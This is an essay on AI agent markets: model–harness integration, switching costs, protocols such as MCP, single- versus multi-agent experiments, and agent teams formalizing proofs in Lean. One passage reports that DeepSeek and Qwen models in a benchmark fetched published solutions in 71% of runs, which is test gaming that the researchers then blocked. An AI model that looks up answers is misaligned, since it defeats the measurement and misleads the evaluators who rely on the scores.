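The clearest evidence of unmet need comes from long tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents finish the work the company's researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures.

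| Work given to agents | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | 46% in October 2026, up from 23% in March |
| Tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | 35% in October 2026, up from 13% in March |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79%, August 1 to October 18 |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25%, August 1 to October 18 |

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents between March and October. The figures understate the progress if researchers assigned harder work as the agents improved, and overstate it if they learned which jobs suit an agent.

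An agent can be worth using long before it is good enough for its users. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours and checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour. At a 46% success rate, the agent saves an average of 0.46 × 3 − 0.5 = 0.88 hours per task, and even at 25% it saves an average of 15 minutes. Raising the rate from 46% to 80% would save about one more hour per task, so the researcher still has a good reason to pay for a better model.

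OpenAI's researchers behave as if they want more. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September, partly because some moved to more expensive models. In a survey, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the best coding agents. These are demanding users for whom price hardly matters, since they don't pay the bill themselves. They also work for a company that sells AI, and the survey question was hypothetical.

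Test scores are becoming less useful for judging whether models are good enough for such users. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an assessment from the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A model can get the top score on a test and still be unable to solve some of its users' problems.

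### Can users have too much intelligence?

Some people doubt that AI could ever overshoot what users need, because each improvement makes harder work possible. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* argues that more capable models let businesses fix processes that once took too much of a specialist's time, so more work becomes worth doing. OpenAI profits if customers believe this, but computing history offers some support. Experts surveyed about Christensen's examples thought overshoot was infrequent in computing, because people kept finding uses for faster processors.

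Growth in token use doesn't necessarily show that users need better models. A company that is satisfied with a model's quality may still run it on ten times as many documents once the price falls. This demand for more output from the same model could continue long after models exceed what users need.

Some tasks also limit how much a better model can be worth. Suppose a company processes 1,000 invoices a month, its model gets 99% of them right, and each error costs $20 to fix. Better accuracy can save the company at most $200 a month. Designing a drug or proving a theorem has no comparable limit, because success leads to a harder problem that someone would pay to solve. Processors followed both patterns, since the chip in a microwave oven has been fast enough for decades, while scientists who simulate the weather still want faster computers.

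Demand for the best models may therefore have no limit, even as AI becomes good enough for more and more existing tasks. The number of such tasks could grow quickly, since the best score on an index of AI capabilities has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Christensen's theory would then predict that services will take on a growing range of tasks that AI already does well enough, while unified agents will always be ahead on the newest and hardest work.

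Whether a model is good enough depends on the task, and users can change the task. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes users moving from short exchanges to delegating long jobs to an agent. For example, a user who once asked for a translated email might instead ask an agent to negotiate with a foreign supplier. Translation is then one step in a much harder job, and the user may never choose a translation service. AI could be more than good enough at each step and still fall short on the job as a whole.

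The table below sorts tasks by the evidence available. Most figures on users' choices date from 2025, so tasks may have moved toward "sufficient" since then.

| Task | Is AI good enough? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Research tasks of 4–8 hours | Short of need | OpenAI's agents complete 35% without help |
| Code to run and serve models | Short of need | OpenAI's agents complete 25% without help |
| Monitoring training runs | Unclear | Agents succeed 79% of the time, but the rate researchers need is unknown |
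| Everyday programming | Unclear | Users adopt better models quickly, but a fast, cheap one took the lead in 2025 |
| Roleplay | Unclear | Open-weight models gained share, perhaps because they have fewer restrictions |
| Legal requests | Unclear | Users pay very little but upgrade quickly |
| Short translations | Sufficient | Users choose the least capable models of any category and pay little |
| Trivia | Probably sufficient | Users choose weak, cheap models and are slow to upgrade |

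## AI companies, their agent software and where profits go

AI agents fall furthest short of users' needs on long research and programming tasks. Christensen's theory therefore predicts that the best agents for this work will come from companies that design the model and its harness together, and that these companies will earn high profits.

An agent product depends on roughly five layers: chips, the data centers that house and power them, the model, its harness, and the application that connects the agent to a customer's work. The last two often overlap. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, is both a harness and a product that programmers buy. This table shows who supplied each layer for five companies in late 2026.

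| Company | Chips | Data centers | Models | Harness and applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Mostly its own | Its own | Its own (Gemini) | Its own |
| Microsoft | Mostly Nvidia's | Mostly its own | OpenAI's, Anthropic's and its own | Its own, partly based on Anthropic's |
| OpenAI | Mostly Nvidia's | Mostly rented | Its own (GPT) | Its own (Codex, ChatGPT) |
| Anthropic | Other companies' | Mostly rented | Its own (Claude) | Its own (Claude Code, Claude Cowork) |
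| Apple | Its own, plus Nvidia's for its most capable model | Its own, plus Google's | Its own, developed with Google | Its own (Siri) |

Owning several layers may help a company design them together. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 could take in 2 million tokens at once, more than any rival. Thompson thought this almost certainly required the model's developers to work with the engineers who built Google's infrastructure.

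### Thompson's change of mind

Despite that example, Thompson argued in Stratechery in May 2024 that models would become commodities because they would not differ enough. He expected most of the value to come from platforms that treat models like processors, so that an application improves when a better model arrives without its developer needing to know the details. He made an exception for artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most intellectual work, because building it would require every possible efficiency, which would favor an integrated company such as Google.

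Thompson reversed his position in Stratechery's *Agents Over Bubbles* (March 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had drawn little attention when it was released in November 2025. In December, programmers using it in Claude Code suddenly seemed able to do previously impossible things, which Thompson attributed to changes in the harness. He concluded that the fit between model and harness sets agents apart. If so, by the conservation of attractive profits, Anthropic and OpenAI would earn far more than suppliers of interchangeable models.

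The December episode is weaker evidence than it seems that a model and its harness need to come from one company. If a new version of Claude Code made an existing model much more useful, then harnesses matter, but the same changes might have helped a rival's model just as much.

### Copilot Cowork

Thompson's main evidence was Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work that Microsoft announced in March 2026 alongside a new plan costing $99 a month, twice as much as its previous top plan. Copilot Cowork was essentially Anthropic's Claude Cowork, running in Microsoft's cloud with access to the customer's data. Microsoft had been telling customers that models were interchangeable, but Copilot Cowork worked only with Anthropic's. Thompson took this as an admission that a good agent needs an integrated model and harness, "at least for now".

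That evidence was out of date after about six months. Cowork became generally available on June 16 (Moore 2026, *Microsoft makes Copilot Cowork open to everyone*). By September 23, Microsoft was offering both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol throughout Copilot, including in Cowork (rquickenden 2026, *New models and auto-routing come to M365 Copilot*). In November, Microsoft's Jared Spataro announced the change, writing that "no single lab is the best at everything" (Spataro 2026, *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*). Copilot now chooses a model for each task automatically, and employees can also pick one from OpenAI or Anthropic. When Anthropic's newest model reached Cowork that month, Microsoft's *Available today* (2026) presented it as one more choice.

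Cowork offers a choice of models, but they may not all work equally well there, and Microsoft may have adapted the harness to each one. Comparing how often each model completes the same Cowork tasks would show how much the pairing of model and harness matters. Anthropic remains an important supplier, and Microsoft plans to turn Claude on by default for British Copilot users on December 9, according to *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* (Constantin, 2026).

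Microsoft's earlier decision to use Anthropic's models fits Christensen's theory poorly. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter article based on reporting by The Information, recounts that customers complained in the summer of 2025 that Copilot was buggy and bad at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint. Charles Lamanna, then a Microsoft president, proposed paying Anthropic for models even though Microsoft already had OpenAI's, which he says was "heresy" at the time. Microsoft improved an inadequate product by adding a second supplier, as Baldwin and Clark's argument about options would suggest. It has since moved some features to its own models, but *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) describes that as a way to rely less on its partners.

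### The same model in different harnesses

Researchers can test Thompson's claim directly by running one model in several harnesses. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses: Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives a model little more than a command line. Most of the tasks were real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that checks each repair with automatic tests. In early runs with internet access, 71% of attempts by the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published solution, so Liu and Han cut off access and started again.

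They also repeated runs without changing anything, because an agent can solve a task once and fail it the next time. Changing the harness altered the result on about as many tasks as repeating a run did. These are the first-run success rates of four models on all but the hardest tasks.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
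| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7% | 82.7% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.2% | 79.3% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.7% | 71.5% | 66.6% |

Claude had a small but useful advantage in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, where it failed on 4.9% of tasks, compared with 6.9% in mini-SWE-agent. Christensen's theory predicts a larger advantage on harder tasks, but Liu and Han did not find one. Of the 45 hardest problems, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. With so few problems, though, even a real difference of a dozen percentage points would have been detected only about half the time.

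The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of harness. Success rates in Claude Code ranged over 25 points across these four models. Liu and Han cite another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, in which scores differed by 4.9 points across five harnesses running one model and by 16.8 points across twelve models in one harness. Most of those scores came from single runs.

Some pairings of model and harness worked badly. Qwen3.8-27B lost 8 to 9 points in OpenCode, apparently because some of its answers hit a length limit and OpenCode did not let it continue. Yet with a DeepSeek model, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest problems. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) also cites findings that the best design depends on the model. The interface between model and harness therefore doesn't fully meet Christensen and Raynor's condition that it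 be predictable, and a company that buys the two separately has to test them together.

Training could tie models and harnesses together more tightly. The two mostly develop separately, according to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), but developers have reportedly trained some models, including Claude, for particular harnesses. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points in another. Specialized training can therefore make a model hard to move, though this result doesn't measure how much the training helped in the original harness.

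A good harness can also help several models. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) limited a model to about 20,000 tokens of working text and compared two versions of one harness. The improved version shortened old results as space ran out and stepped in when the agent repeated itself. It raised the number of problems solved from 43 to 72 out of 169, and it helped three other models without adjustment. The result supports Thompson's view that harnesses matter, but a specialist could sell such a harness as a module.

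The choice of harness can affect an agent's cost more than its success rate. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks. Success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, but one harness used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. The cheapest was Goose, which works with models from many companies, so customers could save money without an integrated product.

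These experiments cover programming and some data work, where software can check the answers. Joint design may matter more in office work that requires judgment. Tests of existing products also can't measure what a company might gain by designing its next model and harness together from the start.

### Integration to keep customers

Even if joint design adds little to performance, an AI company may want to sell the whole product. In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur (2026) argue that charging for a model's output is a commodity business. When companies sell nearly identical products and can freely change their prices, competition pushes the price down to the cost of producing one more unit, a result economists call the Bertrand paradox. Narayanan and Kapur think AI models fit this pattern unusually well because the leading ones perform similarly and cost similar amounts to develop, and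 customers can easily switch between them.

One analysis compares AI with six earlier industries that required heavy investment. In telecommunications, companies increased fiber capacity 186,000-fold in seven years. Prices crashed, and investors lost about $2 trillion. Higher sales alone would not make up for thin margins at AI companies. To recover an investment of $4 trillion to $8 trillion over five years at a 5% profit margin, the industry would need revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion a year. The higher figure is about a quarter of the world's current economic output.

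Narayanan and Kapur therefore expect AI companies to move into products that customers find hard to leave. An agent accumulates a customer's documents, instructions and records of past work. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Tag, which Narayanan and Kapur describe as perhaps the first major product designed to work like an employee. If a customer uses such an agent on every team, the agent may hold knowledge that the customer has nowhere else.

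Suppose a rival agent is just as good and costs $100,000 a year less, but switching to it would cost $300,000. A customer planning two years ahead would save $200,000 in fees, less than the cost of switching, so it would stay. The current supplier could charge up to $150,000 a year more than the rival before switching became worthwhile.

Thompson argues that a model and harness work better when one company designs them together, which is Christensen's reason for integration. Narayanan and Kapur argue instead that selling the whole product lets a company keep more of the profit. Both arguments imply that Anthropic and OpenAI will sell complete agents and could profit from them, so their success would not show which argument is right. If Thompson is right, customers who move a model to another company's harness should get worse results. If switching costs explain the profits, customers should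 stay with their current agent even after a cheaper rival performs as well.

For programming, Liu and Han's experiments support the second explanation more, because Claude lost so little when it moved. But the experiments don't show that customers are trapped, and Narayanan and Kapur concede that the barriers they describe may not last. Business customers can demand the right to take their data elsewhere, and Microsoft and Google can add agents to office software that companies already buy.

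Models are also less interchangeable than the Bertrand paradox requires, since OpenRouter's customers respond only weakly to price differences between them. Anthropic still earned most of its revenue in early 2026 from selling direct access to its models, and it has had its first profitable quarter. Narayanan and Kapur don't expect a shortage of computing capacity to protect such earnings for long.

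### Standard connections for tools and agents

Several companies have agreed on standards that make parts of an agent easier to replace. One is the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in November 2024. The owner of a tool, such as a calendar, runs a small program that lists what the tool can do and what information each action requires. The harness includes this list in the model's input. When the model outputs a call to the tool, the harness sends the program a request in the standard format and passes the result back to the model.

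Connecting 10 agents to 50 tools could take 500 separate pieces of software, but a shared standard such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol reduces that to 60, one for each agent and each tool. OpenAI and Google adopted the protocol in 2025, and that December Anthropic donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body within the Linux Foundation. Goose, an agent originally made by the payments company Block, now belongs to the same body. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, introduced in April 2025 and also now under the Linux Foundation, lets agents from different companies describe their skills and pass tasks to each other.

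These protocols specify the form of a message but not how an agent will behave. A model can still confuse two tools that follow the standard if their descriptions are similar. The protocols also leave companies free to design the model and harness together. The System/360 similarly had standard connections between its boxes and integrated technology inside them.

Customers can separate the model from the harness too. Goose and OpenCode accept many companies' models, including those available through OpenRouter. Even Claude Code can run other companies' models through software that translates its requests, and Liu and Han tested it this way. A modular programming agent is therefore a practical choice in late 2026. In their experiments, it performed about as well as an integrated one on most tasks.

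### Apple's agreement with Google

Apple's agreement to use Google's technology seemed to treat the model as a replaceable part. The analyst Horace Dediu of Asymco, quoted by Thompson, said Apple licensed Gemini for about $1 billion a year and could switch suppliers if a better model appeared. But Thompson doubted that Apple could build a competitive agent around a licensed model when Microsoft had just given up on doing so.

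The arrangement turned out to be less modular than that debate assumed. Apple and Google said in a joint statement in January that Apple's next models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" (Google, 2026). But in June, Apple's executives said the company used none of the models Google supplies to its own customers, according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). Apple had refined its models using Gemini's outputs and designed most of them for its own chips. Apple describes all five models as "custom-built in collaboration with Google". The most capable one runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. This is Apple's first use of outside data centers for its private AI system, according to the company's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*.

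Apple's engineers had to design one of its on-device models around the hardware, which shows why the company wanted a custom design. The model has 20 billion parameters, too many to keep in a device's working memory, so Apple stores them in flash memory and loads between 1 billion and 4 billion at a time. Flash is too slow to swap parameters for every token, so the model selects which parts to load at the start of a request and updates the selection only occasionally.

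To change suppliers, Apple would need at least some retraining and further work to fit the new models to its devices. Its relationship with its supplier is closer to ASML's with Zeiss than to a computer maker's purchase of a standard chip. Apple kept some flexibility inside the system, where its own software sends each request to one of several models. In Apple's tests, graders preferred the main server model's answers on 64.7% of prompts and its 2025 predecessor's on 8.7%. These tests don't compare Apple with competing agents, so they can't settle Thompson's doubt.

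### When a combined company benefits customers

An integrated company might make a better product but leave its customers with fewer choices. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, analyze this trade-off with a two-period mathematical model. One company develops an AI model, and another, the deployer, adapts it for users and pays a fee for each unit of use. A rival AI model arrives in the second period. The deployer's experience makes the original AI model cheaper to adapt, but not the rival model.

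If the developer and deployer combine, the fee between them disappears, so they have more reason to invest in adapting the model. The amounts of adaptation they choose in the two periods are

$$Q_1=\frac{(1+\eta)\,\theta}{2c},\qquad Q_2=\frac{(1+\eta)(1+kQ_1)\,\theta}{2c}$$

where $\theta$ is revenue per unit of use, $c$ sets the cost of adaptation, $\eta$ measures how much information and support the developer provides, and $k$ is the strength of learning from experience. With the values Xu and colleagues use as an illustration, $\theta=5$, $c=1$ and $\eta=1.5$, the combined company chooses 6.25 units of adaptation in the first period. A separate deployer that paid a fee of 2.5 would keep only half the revenue and choose half as much. If $k$ is 0.1, the combined company's adaptation rises to about 10.2 units in the second period. If $k$ is zero, it stays at 6.25.

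The drawback is that the combined company uses only its own model, even if the rival's would be cheaper to adapt. Xu and colleagues prove that combining raises the two companies' joint profit, the benefit to consumers and total welfare when learning is strong enough, but can lower all three when learning is weak. Letting the combined company use the rival's model for some work does less harm, if any, than banning it completely. Microsoft's Copilot is closer to this arrangement because it offers OpenAI's and Anthropic's models alongside its own.

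This result doesn't address Thompson's main point, because it assumes that the quality of the underlying AI models is fixed and that joint design has no engineering advantage. It is more relevant to Narayanan and Kapur's concern about switching costs, because the experience that makes a combined company more productive also makes a customer reluctant to leave.

Profits can also move to the model's developer without any merger. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes conditions under which a better model replaces the work an application used to do, a problem it calls the "Wrapper Trap". For example, a company that sells software for splitting long documents into pieces loses its business once models can read the whole document. Competition among applications can have a similar effect. In the economic model in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*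 (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025), policies that make applications compete harder on quality always benefit consumers, but they raise the AI supplier's profits and lower those of the companies that build on its technology.

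## Experiments comparing single agents with teams of agents

Researchers have tested how dividing up a job affects the result by giving the same work to one agent and to a team. These experiments are more direct evidence than sales figures, which can't isolate the effect because AI products differ in too many other ways.

A single agent runs one model in a loop and keeps a record of everything it has read and done. In a team, several agents, often copies of the same model, split the job. Each keeps its own record and learns what the others found only through their messages. These messages are the interfaces between agents, and the rest of the team never sees what an agent leaves out of them.

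A team can also look better simply because it does more work. Suppose an agent solves a certain kind of problem 40% of the time. If it makes three independent attempts and a test can recognize a correct answer, it succeeds 1 − 0.6³ = 78% of the time. A team of three agents that scores 70% would beat one attempt by this agent but lose to three. A fair comparison therefore has to give the single agent as much computation as the team.

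### Four kinds of team on six kinds of task

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team, normally with three working agents:

- **Independent.** The agents work separately, and the system joins their answers without comparing them.
- **Centralized.** Another agent, the orchestrator, divides the job, checks the results and combines them.
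- **Decentralized.** The agents debate in rounds until they agree.
- **Hybrid.** An orchestrator directs the agents, which can also message each other.

The latest version of the study covers 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. It uses nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all with the same tools and instructions. The last column of this table shows how far the worst and best kinds of team scored above or below the single agent, as a percentage of the single agent's score.

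| Task | Single agent | Best team | Change across the four kinds of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralized) | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralized) | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralized) | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | −19% to +2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −15% to −2% |
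| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −70% to −39% |

The average change was −0.3%, but teams made a large difference on particular tasks. Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. The planning tasks involved crafting objects in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. In a centralized team, one agent researched the recipe and another checked an inventory that every agent could already see. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the messages between agents used up effort that could have gone into planning.

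Kim and colleagues also estimated how much extra work coordination failures caused. With a single agent set at 1, the estimate was 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralized teams, whose orchestrators could catch mistakes. The difference in failure rates was much smaller. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, a ratio of about 1.2.

Teams generally stopped helping once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks. On the office tasks, however, the best team helped even though single agents already scored 63%. The statistical support is also weaker than the conclusion suggests, because all 260 results come from only six benchmarks. Once Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the decline in a team's benefit as the single agent improves was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105). The results still showed, as expected, that scores are higher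 on tasks single agents do well.

Kim and colleagues say they gave every design the same computing budget, but their figures cast some doubt on this. Centralized teams succeeded about as often as single agents but had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens, which implies that they used about three times as many tokens. If so, some of the teams' gain in financial analysis may come from the extra tokens, and their losses in planning are more striking because they occurred despite them.

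### Stronger models gain less from a team

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, took teams originally built with ChatGPT and ran them with a stronger model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The next table gives the scores of a single agent and a team with each model, and the share of the single agent's failures that the team eliminated, calculated from those scores.

| Test | ChatGPT, alone and in a team | Failures eliminated | Gemini, alone and in a team | Failures eliminated |
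|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 67.0%, 87.7% | 63% | 90.2%, 93.2% | 31% |
| MBPP (programming) | 52.2%, 68.2% | 33% | 79.6%, 80.8% | 6% |
| GSM8K (school math) | 77%, 85% | 35% | 93.8%, 94.6% | 13% |

Some of this decline was inevitable, because a model that scores 94% has little room to improve. But the teams also eliminated a smaller share of the remaining failures, so the lack of room can't fully explain the decline. The ChatGPT scores come from the papers that introduced the teams, and the teams' developers had a reason to present their work favorably.

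Information lost between agents explains some of the teams' failures. In one debate over a math problem, an agent found the correct answer, 55. The agents then received a summary that included only the fact that their results were inconsistent, and in the next round the same agent changed its answer to 28.

Teams still did better on AIME, a difficult high school math competition, but they produced 11 times as much text as a single agent and read 220 times as much. Gao and colleagues did not hold computing effort equal, so a single agent might have done as well if it had been given enough extra attempts to match the team's computing effort.

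Later models can also benefit from teams. When Kim and colleagues tested newer models on web research, the best team raised GPT-5.2's score from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3.0 Pro's from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3.0 Flash's from 34% to 48%. All three models had the same score on a general index of ability, so a model's performance on the task itself may predict how much a team helps better than its general ability does. The study's formula for choosing a design had picked the best one in 87% of cases held back from the original experiments, but it wrongly favored the hybrid team for all three new models.

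### One agent with a library of skills

A single agent can imitate some teams by playing each role in turn. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) converted three small teams into single agents. One team had separate agents to break down a math problem, solve it and check the answer. Li turned each role into a skill, a set of instructions with a short description and defined inputs and outputs, and had one agent use all three skills in a single response.

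The single agents used 54% fewer tokens and took 50% less time on average than the teams, mainly because they didn't have to reread the problem and earlier results for each role. They were less accurate in math (92% versus 94%) but more accurate on questions that required combining several facts (88% versus 84%). Both versions scored 100% in programming, but that test checked only whether the code had valid syntax, not whether it worked. All three tests were fairly easy, and Li used only one small model, GPT-4o-mini.

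The method works only when agents can take turns, share all their information and use the same model. It can't reproduce a debate between opponents, several independent attempts, or a team whose members have private information or different models. Customers who want to combine services from several companies often need agents with private information and agents that use different models.

A single agent can also have too many skills to choose from. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o picked the right skill more than 90% of the time from libraries of up to 20, but only about 20% of the time from a library of 200. Similar skill descriptions caused many of the errors. The models made no mistakes with 20 clearly different skills, but accuracy fell by 18 to 30 percentage points when the 20 consisted of ten pairs of similar ones. The models chose more accurately when the skills were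 sorted into categories and they picked a category first.

Li's single agent is still partly modular, because a developer can replace one skill without changing the rest. Its advantage came from keeping the whole job in one record, which a system with separate parts can also do.

### How many agents?

A larger team can save time only if its members can work simultaneously. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the greatest possible speedup as

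$$S=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/n}$$

where $p$ is the share of the work that can proceed in parallel and $n$ is the number of workers. Five agents can finish a job up to 3.6 times as fast if 90% of it can proceed in parallel, but only 1.2 times as fast if 20% can.

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested teams of up to five copies of a model on sets of 20 programming tasks. When the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, the median speedup over a single agent was 1.36. When the agents divided the tasks themselves, it was 0.88, so a typical team was slower than one agent. These agents overwrote each other's files and started tasks before finishing their prerequisites. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19.

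Self-organized teams had one advantage: an agent could take over work from a slower one. But even when the researchers assigned the tasks, teams used 5.8 times as many tokens on average as a single agent to finish 1.13 times as fast on tasks that mostly had to be done in order.

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (November 2026), Wu, Liang and Hu tried teams of 1 to 32 agents on eight web development projects. Token use per agent was lowest with six to eight agents and rose in larger teams, but total token use kept rising as teams grew. For example, if one agent uses 200,000 tokens on a project and eight use 120,000 each, the team uses fewer tokens per agent but 960,000 in all. This part of the study also did not measure the quality of the software, so the results do not show that eight is the best size.

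### What the experiments say about Christensen's theory

In Gao and colleagues' tests, dividing the work helped less as models improved. This seems to contradict Christensen, who expected modular products to gain ground as a technology improves. But the tests measured accuracy, while Christensen thought modular products win late customers through speed, customization and lower cost, even if they perform slightly worse.

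The experiments that measured cost favored single agents, but they give an incomplete picture because most of the teams were copies of one model. Suppose a job costs $1 with a single agent, and a team needs three times as many tokens. With copies of the same model, the team costs $3. If a model that costs 5% as much per token handles 80% of the team's tokens, the price falls to $0.72. Customers could make this saving only if the cheaper model did its share well enough.

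The studies offer even less evidence about combining different companies' products. Kim and colleagues tested just one team that mixed suppliers, with a Gemini model directing copies of GPT-5. It scored 17% on web research, 20 percentage points below a team that used only the Gemini model. One pairing on one benchmark can't show whether mixing suppliers generally hurts. The agents also exchanged ordinary text, which is a much looser interface than a published standard.

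The results fit Baldwin and Clark's emphasis on independent parts better than they fit Christensen's account. Single agents scored only 35% in financial analysis, so Christensen's theory would favor an integrated design there. But teams did far better, because the parts of the job were fairly independent. In planning, where the steps depended on one another, teams did much worse.

### Dozens of agents and one proof

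In 2026, teams of dozens of agents wrote very long mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published the first correct proof in 1995, but writing it in Lean required spelling out every step that mathematicians normally skip. Dozens of copies of Claude did this in 11 days, with occasional instructions from one researcher. They wrote 13 million lines and about six billion tokens.

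The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents also duplicated each other's work, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group whose members helped build Prove2Me, the platform that Anthropic then adopted. Prove2Me keeps a shared map of which theorems depend on which others. It stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof, so an agent can use a result without reading another agent's proof. Agents can also search descriptions of existing theorems to avoid proving them again.

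In October 2026, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large class of mathematical symmetries. The original proof is about 15,000 pages long. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce the Lean version, which has 43 million lines. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, includes the initial plan they gave the agents. The plan resembles the design rules that IBM's engineers wrote before dividing up the System/360.

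Formal proofs suit this kind of division because they meet Christensen and Raynor's three conditions almost perfectly. A theorem's statement specifies everything another agent needs to know about it, and Lean verifies that the proof establishes the statement. A theorem that Lean has accepted holds wherever another agent correctly applies it, so the interactions are predictable. Two sections of a Boeing 787, by contrast, could each match their drawings and still form a weak joint.

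Lean doesn't check whether a statement means what its writer intended, or whether an unproved statement is worth pursuing. Anthropic therefore checked that the final theorem matched the version in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean proofs. In Anthropic's day-by-day account, an agent also worked out whether a statement on the platform was true before relying on it. A false statement could not have made the finished proof wrong, because no agent could have proved it, but it could have wasted a lot of work.

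Agents can also work on many parts of a proof in parallel. FormaTheoria, a separate project to check parts of the same classification, mapped 30,298 statements, and its longest chain of dependent results had 458 levels. If every statement took equally long to prove, enough agents could finish about 66 times as fast as one. The project's actual speedup from parallel work was 4.2, according to China Science Daily (2026), partly because it made changes one at a time when they could affect the whole proof.

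These projects show that a divided system can succeed on work at the limit of what AI can do, as Shah expected of assembled systems. Neither Anthropic nor Axiom reported a comparison with a single agent given the same computing effort, so a single agent might also have succeeded, though it would certainly have taken longer. If 40 agents worked throughout Anthropic's 11 days, one agent working at the same speed would need 440 days.

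The agents in the Fermat proof were all copies of one Anthropic model, so the proof is not evidence for using separate suppliers either. But a platform like Prove2Me could make mixing suppliers easier, because a contributor doesn't have to trust another company's model if Lean has checked its proof. Most work has no such checker, so success in formal mathematics is a poor guide to how well agents from different companies would cooperate on a legal case or a marketing plan.

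### A direct test

To test Christensen's theory, researchers would need to compare three systems on the same job:

- A unified agent that does the whole job with one model and a harness designed for it.
- A team of copies of that model.
- A set of services from several companies, connected by fixed interfaces so that a customer can replace any one of them.

Comparing the unified agent with the team would show the effect of dividing the work, and comparing the team with the services would show the effect of letting customers mix suppliers. All three should have the same budget in dollars, because a comparison at equal token counts would leave out the savings from cheap models.

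The job could be checking supplier contracts for costly terms. Before seeing any results, customers would say how many of these terms a system must find. Researchers would check that figure by offering them a more accurate system at a higher price. The customers would then try all three systems on their own contracts and pay for the one they prefer. Researchers would repeat the test with each new generation of models.

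Suppose customers need 90% accuracy. With these invented scores, Christensen's theory makes a clear prediction for each generation.

| Generation | Unified agent | Services | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 55% | Unified agent |
| 2 | 93% | 82% | Unified agent |
| 3 | 98% | 94% | Services, if they are cheaper, faster or easier to customize |

The results would count against the theory if most customers chose services in the first generation, or kept paying extra for the unified agent in the third. To also test Baldwin and Clark's explanation, researchers could let half the customers replace individual services between generations and make the other half keep their original set. If the first group's systems improved much faster, the option to replace services would be valuable even before AI was good enough.

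Such a test would need far more tasks than most current experiments use. Reliably distinguishing 90% accuracy from 85% takes about 700 contracts per system. Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks for each combination in software repair and command-line work, so the margin of error was typically 20 percentage points either way.
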